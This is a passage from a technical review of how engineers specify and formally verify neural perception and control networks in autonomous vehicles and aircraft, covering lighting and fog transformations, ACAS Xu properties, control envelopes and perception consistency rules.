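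Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for runs of unknown length. Suppose each stretch causes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise returns the aircraft to an acceptable range of starting conditions. Then $k$ stretches cause an error with probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. In bright light, they prove that the assumption holds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the bound is 9.6 per cent after ten stretches. For bright and dark stretches in any order, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after five.

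Within each lighting condition, the method still assumes that errors depend only on the current state, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge. Errors that persist from one image to the next would break this assumption, as in the earlier examples.

The choice of states also affects the estimated probability of an error. Within 40 steps, this probability is above 0.9 in the three-position model and 0.307 in the pooled model with five positions. The models also combine position and heading errors differently, but the number of positions probably explains most of the gap, because with only three, a single wrong turn takes the aircraft from the centre to the edge.

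*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model with simulated crashes. In the CARLA simulator, a car used the YOLO11 detector to brake for a stationary car. The team recorded 181,000 detection results during 500 approaches at constant speed. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and 330 of these runs ended in a crash.

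The team divided the distance to the obstacle into intervals and used the measured detection rate in each as a transition probability. Whatever the width of the intervals, the predicted range never contained the true probability of avoiding a crash. The measured rates were uncertain, and the detection rate also changed within each interval. The team therefore replaced each rate with a range,

$$[\,\underline{p} - \delta,\; \overline{p} + \delta\,],$$

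where $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are the ends of a confidence interval and $\delta$ is the estimated change in the detection rate across the distance interval. The new predictions contained the true value at every width, but they became very imprecise for wide intervals. Without $\delta$, the method worked only for narrow ones.

This result supports the corrected method, but only for one red Toyota Prius in one simulator. The confidence intervals treat the 181,000 results as independent, although they came from only 500 approaches. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses similar ranges, but its model samples the conditions again at each step, so it cannot represent an evening that stays dark.

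### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can prove some contracts and test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, test results and assumptions, such as a manufacturer's guarantee for a sensor. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both hold is at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$.

In the paper's main example, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. The following car uses the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera.

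| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
| Laser is accurate without rain or snow | Assumed |
| Filter returns the median | Proved |
| Controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proved |
| Full braking slows the car as expected, with probability 99% | Assumed |
| Measured distance is accurate in all other conditions | Tested |

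When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Both are accurate in 35 per cent of the scenes, so the team simulated only the rest. After eight hours, the tool gave a lower bound of 95.59 per cent for perception and $95.59 + 99 - 100 = 94.59$ per cent for the car, with 99.8 per cent confidence. Testing perception in all conditions for eight hours gave a lower bound of only 91.55 per cent. Vin and colleagues report that their method exceeded that bound within 15 minutes.

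The published counts cast doubt on that comparison. Outside the favourable conditions, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 tests, or 5.4 per cent. If it never fails in the other 35 per cent of scenes, it should fail in about 3.5 per cent of runs when all conditions are tested. In the team's test of all conditions, it failed in 220 of 3,594 runs, or 6.1 per cent, which is too far above 3.5 per cent to be chance. Either the simulated sensors also fail in favourable conditions, which would contradict the assumed contracts, or the two tests used different mixes of scenes. At a failure rate of 3.5 per cent, testing all conditions would have given a bound of about 94.4 per cent, almost the same as the combined method's bound.

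The benefit is clearer for a drone that had to fly along a wall without coming too close to it or to the ground. Proofs covered 53 per cent of the scenes, and no simulated flight failed. In eight hours, the combined method covered 3,718 scenes, compared with 1,752 for testing alone. This raised the bound from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent, halving the permitted failure rate. This result depends on the assumed contracts for the sensors and the drone's response to commands.

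Both examples use simulated perception instead of a neural network. The car's camera measurement is the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's position estimates are its true position plus simulated errors.

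## From operating conditions to sets of images

To verify a real perception network, engineers have to define the set of images it may receive. They can take a recorded image and describe how the operating conditions would change it. The requirement "The detector works in light rain and low sun" then becomes a statement about that image and every version of it that light rain or low sun could produce.

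### Listing the conditions

The usual starting point is ISO 34503, in which ISO (2023) specifies how to describe an operational design domain. In a public draft of the standard, ISO (2022) requires an objective measure for each condition. The British specification that preceded it, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), suggests these measures and limits:

| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| Light rain | Less than 2.5 mm an hour |
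| Heavy rain | 7.6 to 50 mm an hour |
| Day | More than 2,000 lux |
| Night | Less than 1 lux |
| Position of the sun | Elevation in degrees; ahead, behind, left or right |
| Fog | Distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength |

BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has since replaced this document with a guide to the ISO standard.

The table defines "light rain", but the engineer still has to choose a range of angles for "low sun". None of the measures describes an image, so the next step is to determine how each condition affects an image.

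### Finding what a condition does to the camera

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted a method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study. They divided computer vision into seven locations, including light sources, the medium that light passes through, objects, the camera's optics and its electronics. They described each location by parameters, 52 in total, and combined every parameter with 17 guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "where else". At least three experts then interpreted each combination. One row reads as follows:

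| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposure of lit objects |

The work took a year and produced 947 entries. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that the list has since grown to more than 1,000.

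The list seems to identify difficult images. Experts judged 289 entries relevant to stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two images, and marked where these hazards appeared in three public datasets. Six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the marked areas as in the images overall. The experts found only 76 of the 289 hazards in the KITTI images, so a good score on KITTI doesn't show that an algorithm can handle the rest.

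An entry such as "overexposure of lit objects" describes the effect only in words, but a verifier needs a formula with a parameter for the strength of the effect.

### Two numbers instead of three million

For changes in lighting, the simplest formula is

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. Researchers have used transformations of this kind for verification since at least *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018).

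If pixel values are proportional to the light that reaches the sensor, both parameters have a physical meaning. $\alpha$ is the illumination divided by the illumination in the original image, and $\beta$ is stray light, for example from a low sun scattering in the lens. An image recorded at 10,000 lux would need $\alpha = 0.2$ at the 2,000-lux limit for daytime. A real camera compensates with a longer exposure, so the engineer should measure the variation that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining variation is 20 per cent in either direction and that stray light adds at most 0.1. The property is then

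$$\forall \alpha \in [0.8, 1.2],\ \beta \in [0, 0.1]:\; f(\alpha x_0 + \beta) \in Y.$$

A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, but this set has only two unknowns. The first layer of a network multiplies the image by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. For the altered image it computes

$$W(\alpha x_0 + \beta \mathbf{1}) + b = \alpha\,(W x_0) + \beta\,(W \mathbf{1}) + b,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is an image whose pixels all equal 1. The engineer can calculate $Wx_0$ and $W\mathbf{1}$ once and give the verifier a network with two inputs. Pixels above 0.75 need extra care because they can exceed 1, where a real sensor saturates.

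The smaller set is also more realistic. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has the value 0.4 and the road behind it 0.5. If every pixel may change independently by up to 0.05, both can become 0.45 and the pedestrian disappears, so no network could pass. With the two-parameter formula, the difference between the coat and the road never falls below $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) applies this kind of encoding to a prototype from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero) and classifies 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images as aircraft, vehicles, people or "negative". It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. For each of these, the researchers used the verifier Marabou to check whether changes in brightness, contrast or pixel noise could alter the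 classification. The analysis of brightness and noise finished for 1,097 images within a limit of 80 hours per image.

The team found the network much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes, and called this reassuring because outdoor lighting is unpredictable. But no network can be more robust to noise than to a brightness change of the same size, because noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel includes brightening every pixel by 0.1.

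Elboher and colleagues tested brightness changes of up to 0.5. *VerifIoU* (2024) tested changes of up to 0.02 on runway images, and *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) used 80 to 120 per cent of the original brightness. These limits look like round numbers chosen for convenience. A proof over such a range is valid, but it doesn't support a claim about daytime driving until someone has measured how much the camera's images vary during the day.

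### Limits based on human vision

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes setting the range by experiment. If a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the network's either. Hu, Salay and colleagues used CV-HAZOP to select eight changes, including frost, blur, contrast and brightness. To compare the changes on one scale, they scored each altered image with an existing formula for perceived image quality, where 0 means no visible loss and values near 1 mean that hardly any of the original information remains.

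About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. For each kind of change, the team collected five answers for each of 1,000 altered images and 1,000 originals. It then looked for the point at which accuracy dropped significantly, and the point at which people's answers for the altered image stopped matching those for the original.

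| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness instead. The limits apply to one collection of photographs. On a dataset of much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61.

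This is a better way to justify the limits than choosing a round number, but the limits depend on the size of the experiment. With more participants, a smaller drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant, so the permitted range shrinks. The quality formula is also too complicated for most verifiers, so Hu and colleagues check networks by sampling. In their example, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise within the human range. It failed the requirement because the team could not rule out a true loss above zero with 95 per cent confidence. An average like this can hide a serious weakness, because a network that lost 5 points in the hardest tenth of cases and none elsewhere would show an average loss of only half a point.

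Human vision also sets a different standard from the operational design domain. If people cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun, the human range excludes that image. But the car still has to avoid the pedestrian if the domain includes low sun, either by driving more slowly or using another sensor.

### Haze, contrast and blur

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, look for the strength at which a network starts to fail, and leave it to engineers to compare that with the expected conditions. Their formula for haze is

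$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C,$$

where $C$ is the colour of the haze and $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). For contrast they use $(x - 0.5\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, limited to values between 0 and 1, and for blur a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

They tested six networks that classify German speed-limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. The network that was most accurate on clear images (98.8 per cent) fell behind another once $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 0.7. A network that performed well in haze did poorly when the contrast changed. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on how the two best networks classified 50 km/h signs, but only because both classify a plain, haze-coloured image as a 50 km/h sign.

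These results come from testing, but Paterson and colleagues also used Marabou to prove results for haze, with the two smallest networks and 30 images. A proof covers every strength of haze up to the limit, whereas a test at one strength can miss an error at a lower one. In all 30 cases, the proof and the tests gave the same limit. The proofs also show that a network's tolerance of pixel noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of haze. On one image, the second network tolerated three times as much noise as the first, but less haze (0.525 compared with 0.623).

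The fog measure in the ODD table gives these numbers a physical meaning. If light falls to 5 per cent over a distance $V$, the haze in front of an object at distance $d$ is

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

On another image, the two networks failed at $\varepsilon = 0.451$ and $0.225$. For a sign 30 metres away, these values correspond to fog with $V$ of about 150 and 350 metres. An engineer could compare these values of $V$ directly with the operational design domain.

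The conversion works for a cropped sign because the whole sign is at the same distance. In a whole road scene with $V = 100$ metres, $\varepsilon$ is 0.26 for an object 10 metres away and 0.78 for one 50 metres away, so a formula with one value of $\varepsilon$ for the whole image would be wrong for most of the scene.

### Blending two rendered images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a fog formula that accounts for distance. It reproduced the fog images of the CARLA simulator fairly well, explaining 85 per cent of the variation in the road area, but their networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. They therefore replaced the formula with two images from the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in the full condition, and blended them:

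$$x(s) = x^{\text{clear}} + s\,(x^{\text{cond}} - x^{\text{clear}}), \qquad s \in [0,1].$$

The verifier then has one unknown, $s$. The team applied this method to fog, night and low sun on two simulated roads, using four networks of 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs that turn an image directly into a steering command. The car had 67 centimetres of spare room on each side, and they calculated the steering error that would use it up within 1.85 seconds. A network passed if its average steering change over the route stayed within that limit, whatever the strength of the condition at each position.

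The result agreed with simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network did not pass, because the verifier can vary the strength from position to position, while each drive uses a single strength. For the network trained on clear images of an urban road, the worst strength was intermediate. In low sun, the average change was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at $s = 0.60$. In fog, it was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at $s = 0.41$.

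Ghalan and colleagues say these intermediate values explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car drove with each condition at full strength, where the average change was within the limit, so these values can't be the explanation. Averaging may have hidden large errors. The urban route has 133 positions about 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at six successive positions adds only 0.45 of the limit to the average, but it would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. Errors to the left and right can also cancel out in the average.

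An intermediate blend may not match any real condition either. As the sun sinks, shadows grow longer and move across the road, but in the blend they fade in without moving.

### Producing the image from the state

All these methods start from a recorded or rendered image, so a proof covers only the scenes in the collection. To cover every position of a vehicle, engineers can put a second network $g$ in front of $f$ to produce an image from the vehicle's state $s$ and further inputs $z$ for everything else that affects the image. The verifier then analyses $f(g(s,z))$, which has only a few inputs. This is Girard-Satabin and colleagues' simulator property, with a network in place of the simulator. *Generate and Verify* (2020) is an early example. When the proof fails, $g$ can turn the counterexample into an image for an engineer to inspect.

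Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a smaller system related to TaxiNet. They trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which learns to imitate its training images, on pictures from a flight simulator. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers with no physical meaning. To make verification possible, they reduced the colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replaced the GAN with a simpler network of 232,000 parameters trained to imitate it. A proof then covers every starting state in a small cell and every image the generator can produce from those states.

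*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) extended the method to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The paper's verifier left more than a third of the starting states undecided.

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, closed this gap with a stronger verification procedure. They also built a better generator, whose additional inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting. The state determines the layout of the scene, and the conditions then rescale and shift the result:

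$$h' = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z).$$

This is the same formula as for contrast and brightness, but the generator applies it to both the final image and the layer before it, and learns from examples how $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the conditions. The colour version has 29,000 parameters, about 130 times fewer than the earlier GAN, and reproduced unseen images more accurately.

| Generator and verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
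|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row.

Perception causes few of the many crashes. The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 m/s and can brake at 7.93 m/s². In about 32 per cent of these starting states, it could not stop in time even with perfect perception.

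The proofs allow the conditions to change at every step, 20 times a second, so they also cover conditions that stay the same throughout a run. However, the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and for the colour version the team replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify. In a comparison of the two types of network, the type that is easier to verify misjudged the distance by 0.38 metres on average, and the original type by 0.17 metres.

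Geometry can replace the learned generator where the scene is known. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ here is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, a lane marking 1.8 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead appears 180 pixels from the centre. If the car may be 0.2 metres further left or right, the marking appears between 160 and 200 pixels from the centre. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) extends such calculations to detailed scenes built from *Gaussian splats*, small, soft-edged blobs of colour. It computes lower and upper limits for every pixel over a given range of camera movement. This can prove, for example, that no object comes into view while the camera turns through a certain angle. However, if an engineer passes only these limits to a verifier, the pixels can again vary independently, and the set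 may include images in which a pedestrian blends into the road.

### Fog at night, rain and real cameras

Conditions also occur together, and some combinations are easy to handle. For example, uniform dimming followed by uniform haze gives $x' = (1-\varepsilon)\alpha x + \varepsilon C$, which again has the form $\alpha x + \beta$. Blends do not combine this way. Suppose a dark coat has the value 0.3 in clear daylight, 0.7 in fog and 0.05 at night, and a white line has the values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in the same conditions. Adding the fog and night changes at full strength gives 0.45 for the coat and 0 for the line, which makes the coat brighter than in clear daylight and the line black. The team would have to render fog at night as a separate condition, so the number of combinations grows as it does for partial operational domains.

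No adequate formula describes how rain changes an image. Drops on the windscreen blur parts of the image, wet asphalt reflects headlights, and falling drops leave streaks in different places in each frame. Ghalan and colleagues gave up on rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, so two images cannot represent it. An engineer can verify a network against blur and reduced contrast, but nobody has shown which amounts of each correspond to rain falling at 2.5 millimetres an hour.

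Even when a condition has a good formula or generator, the proof covers only artificial images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the colour errors of rendered Gaussian-splat scenes. But similar pixels do not guarantee a similar response from the network, as the failed fog formula showed. Engineers can check the response more directly by recording real images in known states and conditions, generating the corresponding artificial ones, and comparing the network's outputs. They can then add the largest difference to the error bound used in the proof, although an unrecorded image could still produce a larger one.

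## Properties taken from physical laws and domain knowledge

If a network receives distances, angles and speeds instead of images, engineers can often derive the required output from physics or knowledge of the task. The best-known properties of this kind concern collisions between aircraft.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early design stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers as input and scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

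Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a verifier and used it to check ten properties of these networks. The third property applies when

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

and requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Here $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder in feet, $\theta$ its direction and $\psi$ its relative heading in radians, and the last two are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second. The intruder is therefore about 500 metres ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft.

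| No. | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | As above | "Clear" is not the worst advisory | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, slower, flying away | Not "clear" | Proved for 42 |
| 5 | Near intruder from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
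| 6, 10 | Distant intruder | "Clear" | Each proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | Violated by 1 |
| 9 | Near intruder, last advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |

These properties came from the table and from what people expected of a sensible system, such as no unnecessary turns and consistent advice within a region. Katz and colleagues did not calculate which advisories prevent collisions. The second property was violated by 35 networks. The explanation given was that the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and this behaviour was judged acceptable, so the fault was in the property. Checking the eighth property revealed a real disagreement with the table, to be fixed by retraining.

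The third property covers about one part in 40 million of the volume of possible inputs. It rules out only "clear of conflict", so it permits a turn towards the intruder. It also applies too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet at the same altitude. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, an aircraft making a strong turn of 3 degrees a second moves at most about 22 feet sideways.

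The ten properties remain a standard test for verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification contest included them as 186 tasks, each limited to 116 seconds, although some of the original checks took days.

Engineers can also extract properties from the trained network. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for patterns of active and inactive neurons that guarantee a given output, and used some to split up ACAS Xu proofs. Such a property describes what the network does, so if the network gives bad advice throughout a region, the method can produce a valid property that describes the bad advice.

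### Do the networks prevent collisions?

A safety analysis of collision-avoidance networks has to include how the aircraft move and how later advisories change the outcome. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every near mid-air collision, calculating second by second which earlier states could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state before passing it to the networks. Whenever a path led back to the start of an encounter, they replayed it with the original networks.

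The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the aircraft back into that path.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only for limited ranges of speed. One proof covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers an aircraft at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185. Random simulation would have made the system look safer, because 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude produced only about 17 collisions on average. Even 150 million encounters produced no collision in which the aircraft flew faster than about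 452 feet per second, while the search found one at about 882.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) proves that networks inspired by the same family of systems are safe when aircraft movements stay within given bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters become potentially unsafe. The proof therefore depends on an assumption about pilots and aircraft that no analysis of the network can check.

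### Deriving the property from a safety proof

A better approach is to calculate which advisories are safe in each state, then require the network to give only those. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) did this for a simplified system, and the verifier found thousands of unsafe advisories.

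Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the idea into a general method. They start with a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each state, together with a proof that any controller that stays inside it is safe forever. The proof supplies an invariant set $I$. For a car following another at constant speed, $I$ would contain the states in which the gap is still long enough for the car to brake to the other's speed. A program then converts the envelope into a condition on the network $f$:

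$$\forall x \in I:\; f(x) \in \text{Allowed}(x).$$

If a verifier proves this, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network, with no time limit.

"Deriving Neural Network Properties from System Safety Requirements" tested networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, using an envelope from earlier research. For intruders in level flight, it examined the networks for eight previous advisories. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

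Even the two positive results have a gap, because the analysis ignores "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gives no alert would pass. The third ACAS Xu property forbids that error, but only in the tiny region it covers. The team found counterexamples for these two networks too when intruders climbed or descended.

### A car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete derivation for a small example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's sideways position, and a network uses the latest two readings to change the car's sideways velocity. The system requirement is that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres.

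Let $p_t$ be the car's distance from the centre, $v_t$ its sideways velocity, $w_t$ the wind and $s_t = p_t + e_t$ the sensor reading. The model is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + c(s_t, s_{t-1}),$$

where $c$ is the controller. The property required of the controller is

$$|x| \le 3.25,\; |y| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |c(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25,$$

with $x$ the current reading and $y$ the previous one.

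Both numbers follow from the requirement. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, so the sensor reads at most 3.25. For the other number, the model gives $v_{t-1} + w_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$. Substituting this and replacing positions with readings yields

$$p_{t+1} = \left[c(s_t,s_{t-1}) + 2s_t - s_{t-1}\right] - 2e_t + e_{t-1} + (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

The property keeps the bracketed term below 1.25, the sensor errors add at most $0.5 + 0.25$, and the change in wind adds at most 1. The total is below 3, so the car stays on the road at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

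The full proof has three steps:

1. Any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove this in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.
2. If the network satisfies a translated version of the property, the controller built from it satisfies the original.
3. The actual network satisfies the translated version. The verifier Marabou proves this.

The translation in step 2 is necessary because the network does not receive metres. Its inputs are normalised by $(x+4)/8$, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. With normalised readings $x_0$ and $x_1$, the condition on the output is

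$$|c + 16x_0 - 8x_1 - 4| < 1.25.$$

Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions of the property. An engineer who types the second version by hand can easily make a mistake, and a verifier would then prove the wrong statement without warning. In the Vehicle language, the engineer writes the property once, in metres, and a compiler produces the versions for Marabou and Agda. The compiler also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so Agda rejects the proof if someone retrains the network.

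In an earlier version of the work, also titled *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) report that Marabou needed about 20 seconds for a network with more than 20,000 nodes. They acknowledge that the network is far too large for the problem, since the formula $c = y - 2x$ would satisfy the property exactly.

The derivation works because the network has only two inputs, each input has a known relation to the car's position, and the equations of motion are given. However, the equations don't limit how much the car's sideways velocity can change in one time step. If the reading jumps from −3.25 to 3.25, the property requires a change of more than 8.5 metres per time step, and the model allows it. The derivation also assumes that the sensor's error stays below 0.25 metres. If the position came from a camera and a second network, someone would have to show that this bound holds, which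 brings back all the difficulties with images. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to computer vision because it lacks clear specifications.

### Learned models of physical systems

Physical laws can also supply properties for networks that predict something. Electricity is one example, since the power entering any point of a grid must equal the power leaving it. The 2026 contest included a network that predicts how to run a power grid for a given demand. Ignoring local losses, the main property at each node $i$ is

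$$\left|g_i - l_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $g_i$ is the power generated there, $l_i$ the demand and $p_{ij}$ the power flowing to node $j$. Further properties limit the load on each line, the output of generators and the voltage.

A verifier can check these properties without knowing the correct prediction, which is a large advantage over image recognition. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is less convincing, because nobody has derived it from what the grid can tolerate. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers set it, and the range of demand, by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. That makes a good contest task, but a proof shows only that the imbalance stays below the chosen $\varepsilon$.

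*Monotonicity* is another common property. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. If higher readings mean more wear, the estimate should not rise with them:

$$x_1 \le x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \ge f(x_2).$$

The benchmark checks monotonicity around recorded readings, with shifts of 5 to 20 per cent. A network that predicts 1,000 hours for every part would pass.

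### Rules for what perception reports

Some rules apply to a detector's output regardless of what the image contains. They are part of the *partial specification* introduced earlier, and engineers can use a perception temporal logic to write the rules that span several frames.

**Speed and acceleration.** A pedestrian rarely moves faster than 10 m/s. At ten frames a second, with position errors of up to half a metre, the reported position may change by up to $10 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ metres between frames. A limit on acceleration is useless at this rate because the same errors can produce an apparent acceleration of 200 m/s². Comparing positions one second apart reduces this to 2 m/s².

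**Size and distance.** With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person whose box is 170 pixels tall cannot be 20 metres away, because they would have to be 3.4 metres tall. But if the rule allows heights from 0.5 to 2.2 metres, to include small children, an 85-pixel box is acceptable at any distance from about 6 to 26 metres.

**Overlap.** Two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. The rule has to use positions on the road, since boxes in the image overlap whenever one person stands behind another. It also needs exceptions for pairs such as a cyclist and a bicycle.

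*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each bounding box can have several labels from a set of 41, which describe the object's type, action and location. Most rules forbid two labels from occurring together, such as red and green for a traffic light. Others are implications, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together, the rules reduce the possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million.

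The team kept only rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied. This rightly excluded the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, which people ignore. It also excluded the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some labels violated it by mistake.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video networks, and more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six networks sometimes reported a light as both red and green. Many violations probably come from missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no label above the confidence threshold breaks two rules, which is roughly the average number of violations. The share of predictions that broke a rule also reached 99 per cent at the highest threshold tested.

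The team then used a solver to change labels until every prediction satisfied all 243 rules. In one network, at least 92 per cent of predictions had broken a rule, but the accuracy score was 30.78 both before and after the changes. When the rules were also used in training, the score rose to 31.81. Predictions can therefore satisfy every rule and still include many wrong labels.

### Deleting the pedestrian

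Each rule above restricts either one reported object or a pair of them, so removing an object from the output can never cause a violation. For example, a detector might correctly report a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian in every frame and satisfy all the rules. If it instead missed the pedestrian in every frame, the car and the cyclist would still have plausible speeds, plausible sizes and consistent labels, and they would not overlap. The ROAD-R rule that requires every box to have an object type is not violated either, because the missed pedestrian has no box.

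Rules that compare successive frames cannot catch this error either. To catch it without human labels, a rule has to compare the detector's output with other evidence, for example by requiring every solid cluster of lidar points above the road to belong to a reported object. Such a rule would also raise an alarm for a plastic bag, and it would miss a pedestrian the lidar also missed.

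## Labelled data and annotation rules as the working specification

If a detector never reports a particular pedestrian, a test on labelled images can reveal the miss where physical and logical rules cannot, provided someone has drawn a box around that pedestrian. Developers also train the detector on such boxes, so in practice the boxes define what a pedestrian is. Annotators follow written instructions on who to include, how to treat someone who is half hidden, and when an object is too small to label. These instructions are often the closest thing a project has to a written definition of "pedestrian".

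### Who counts as a pedestrian

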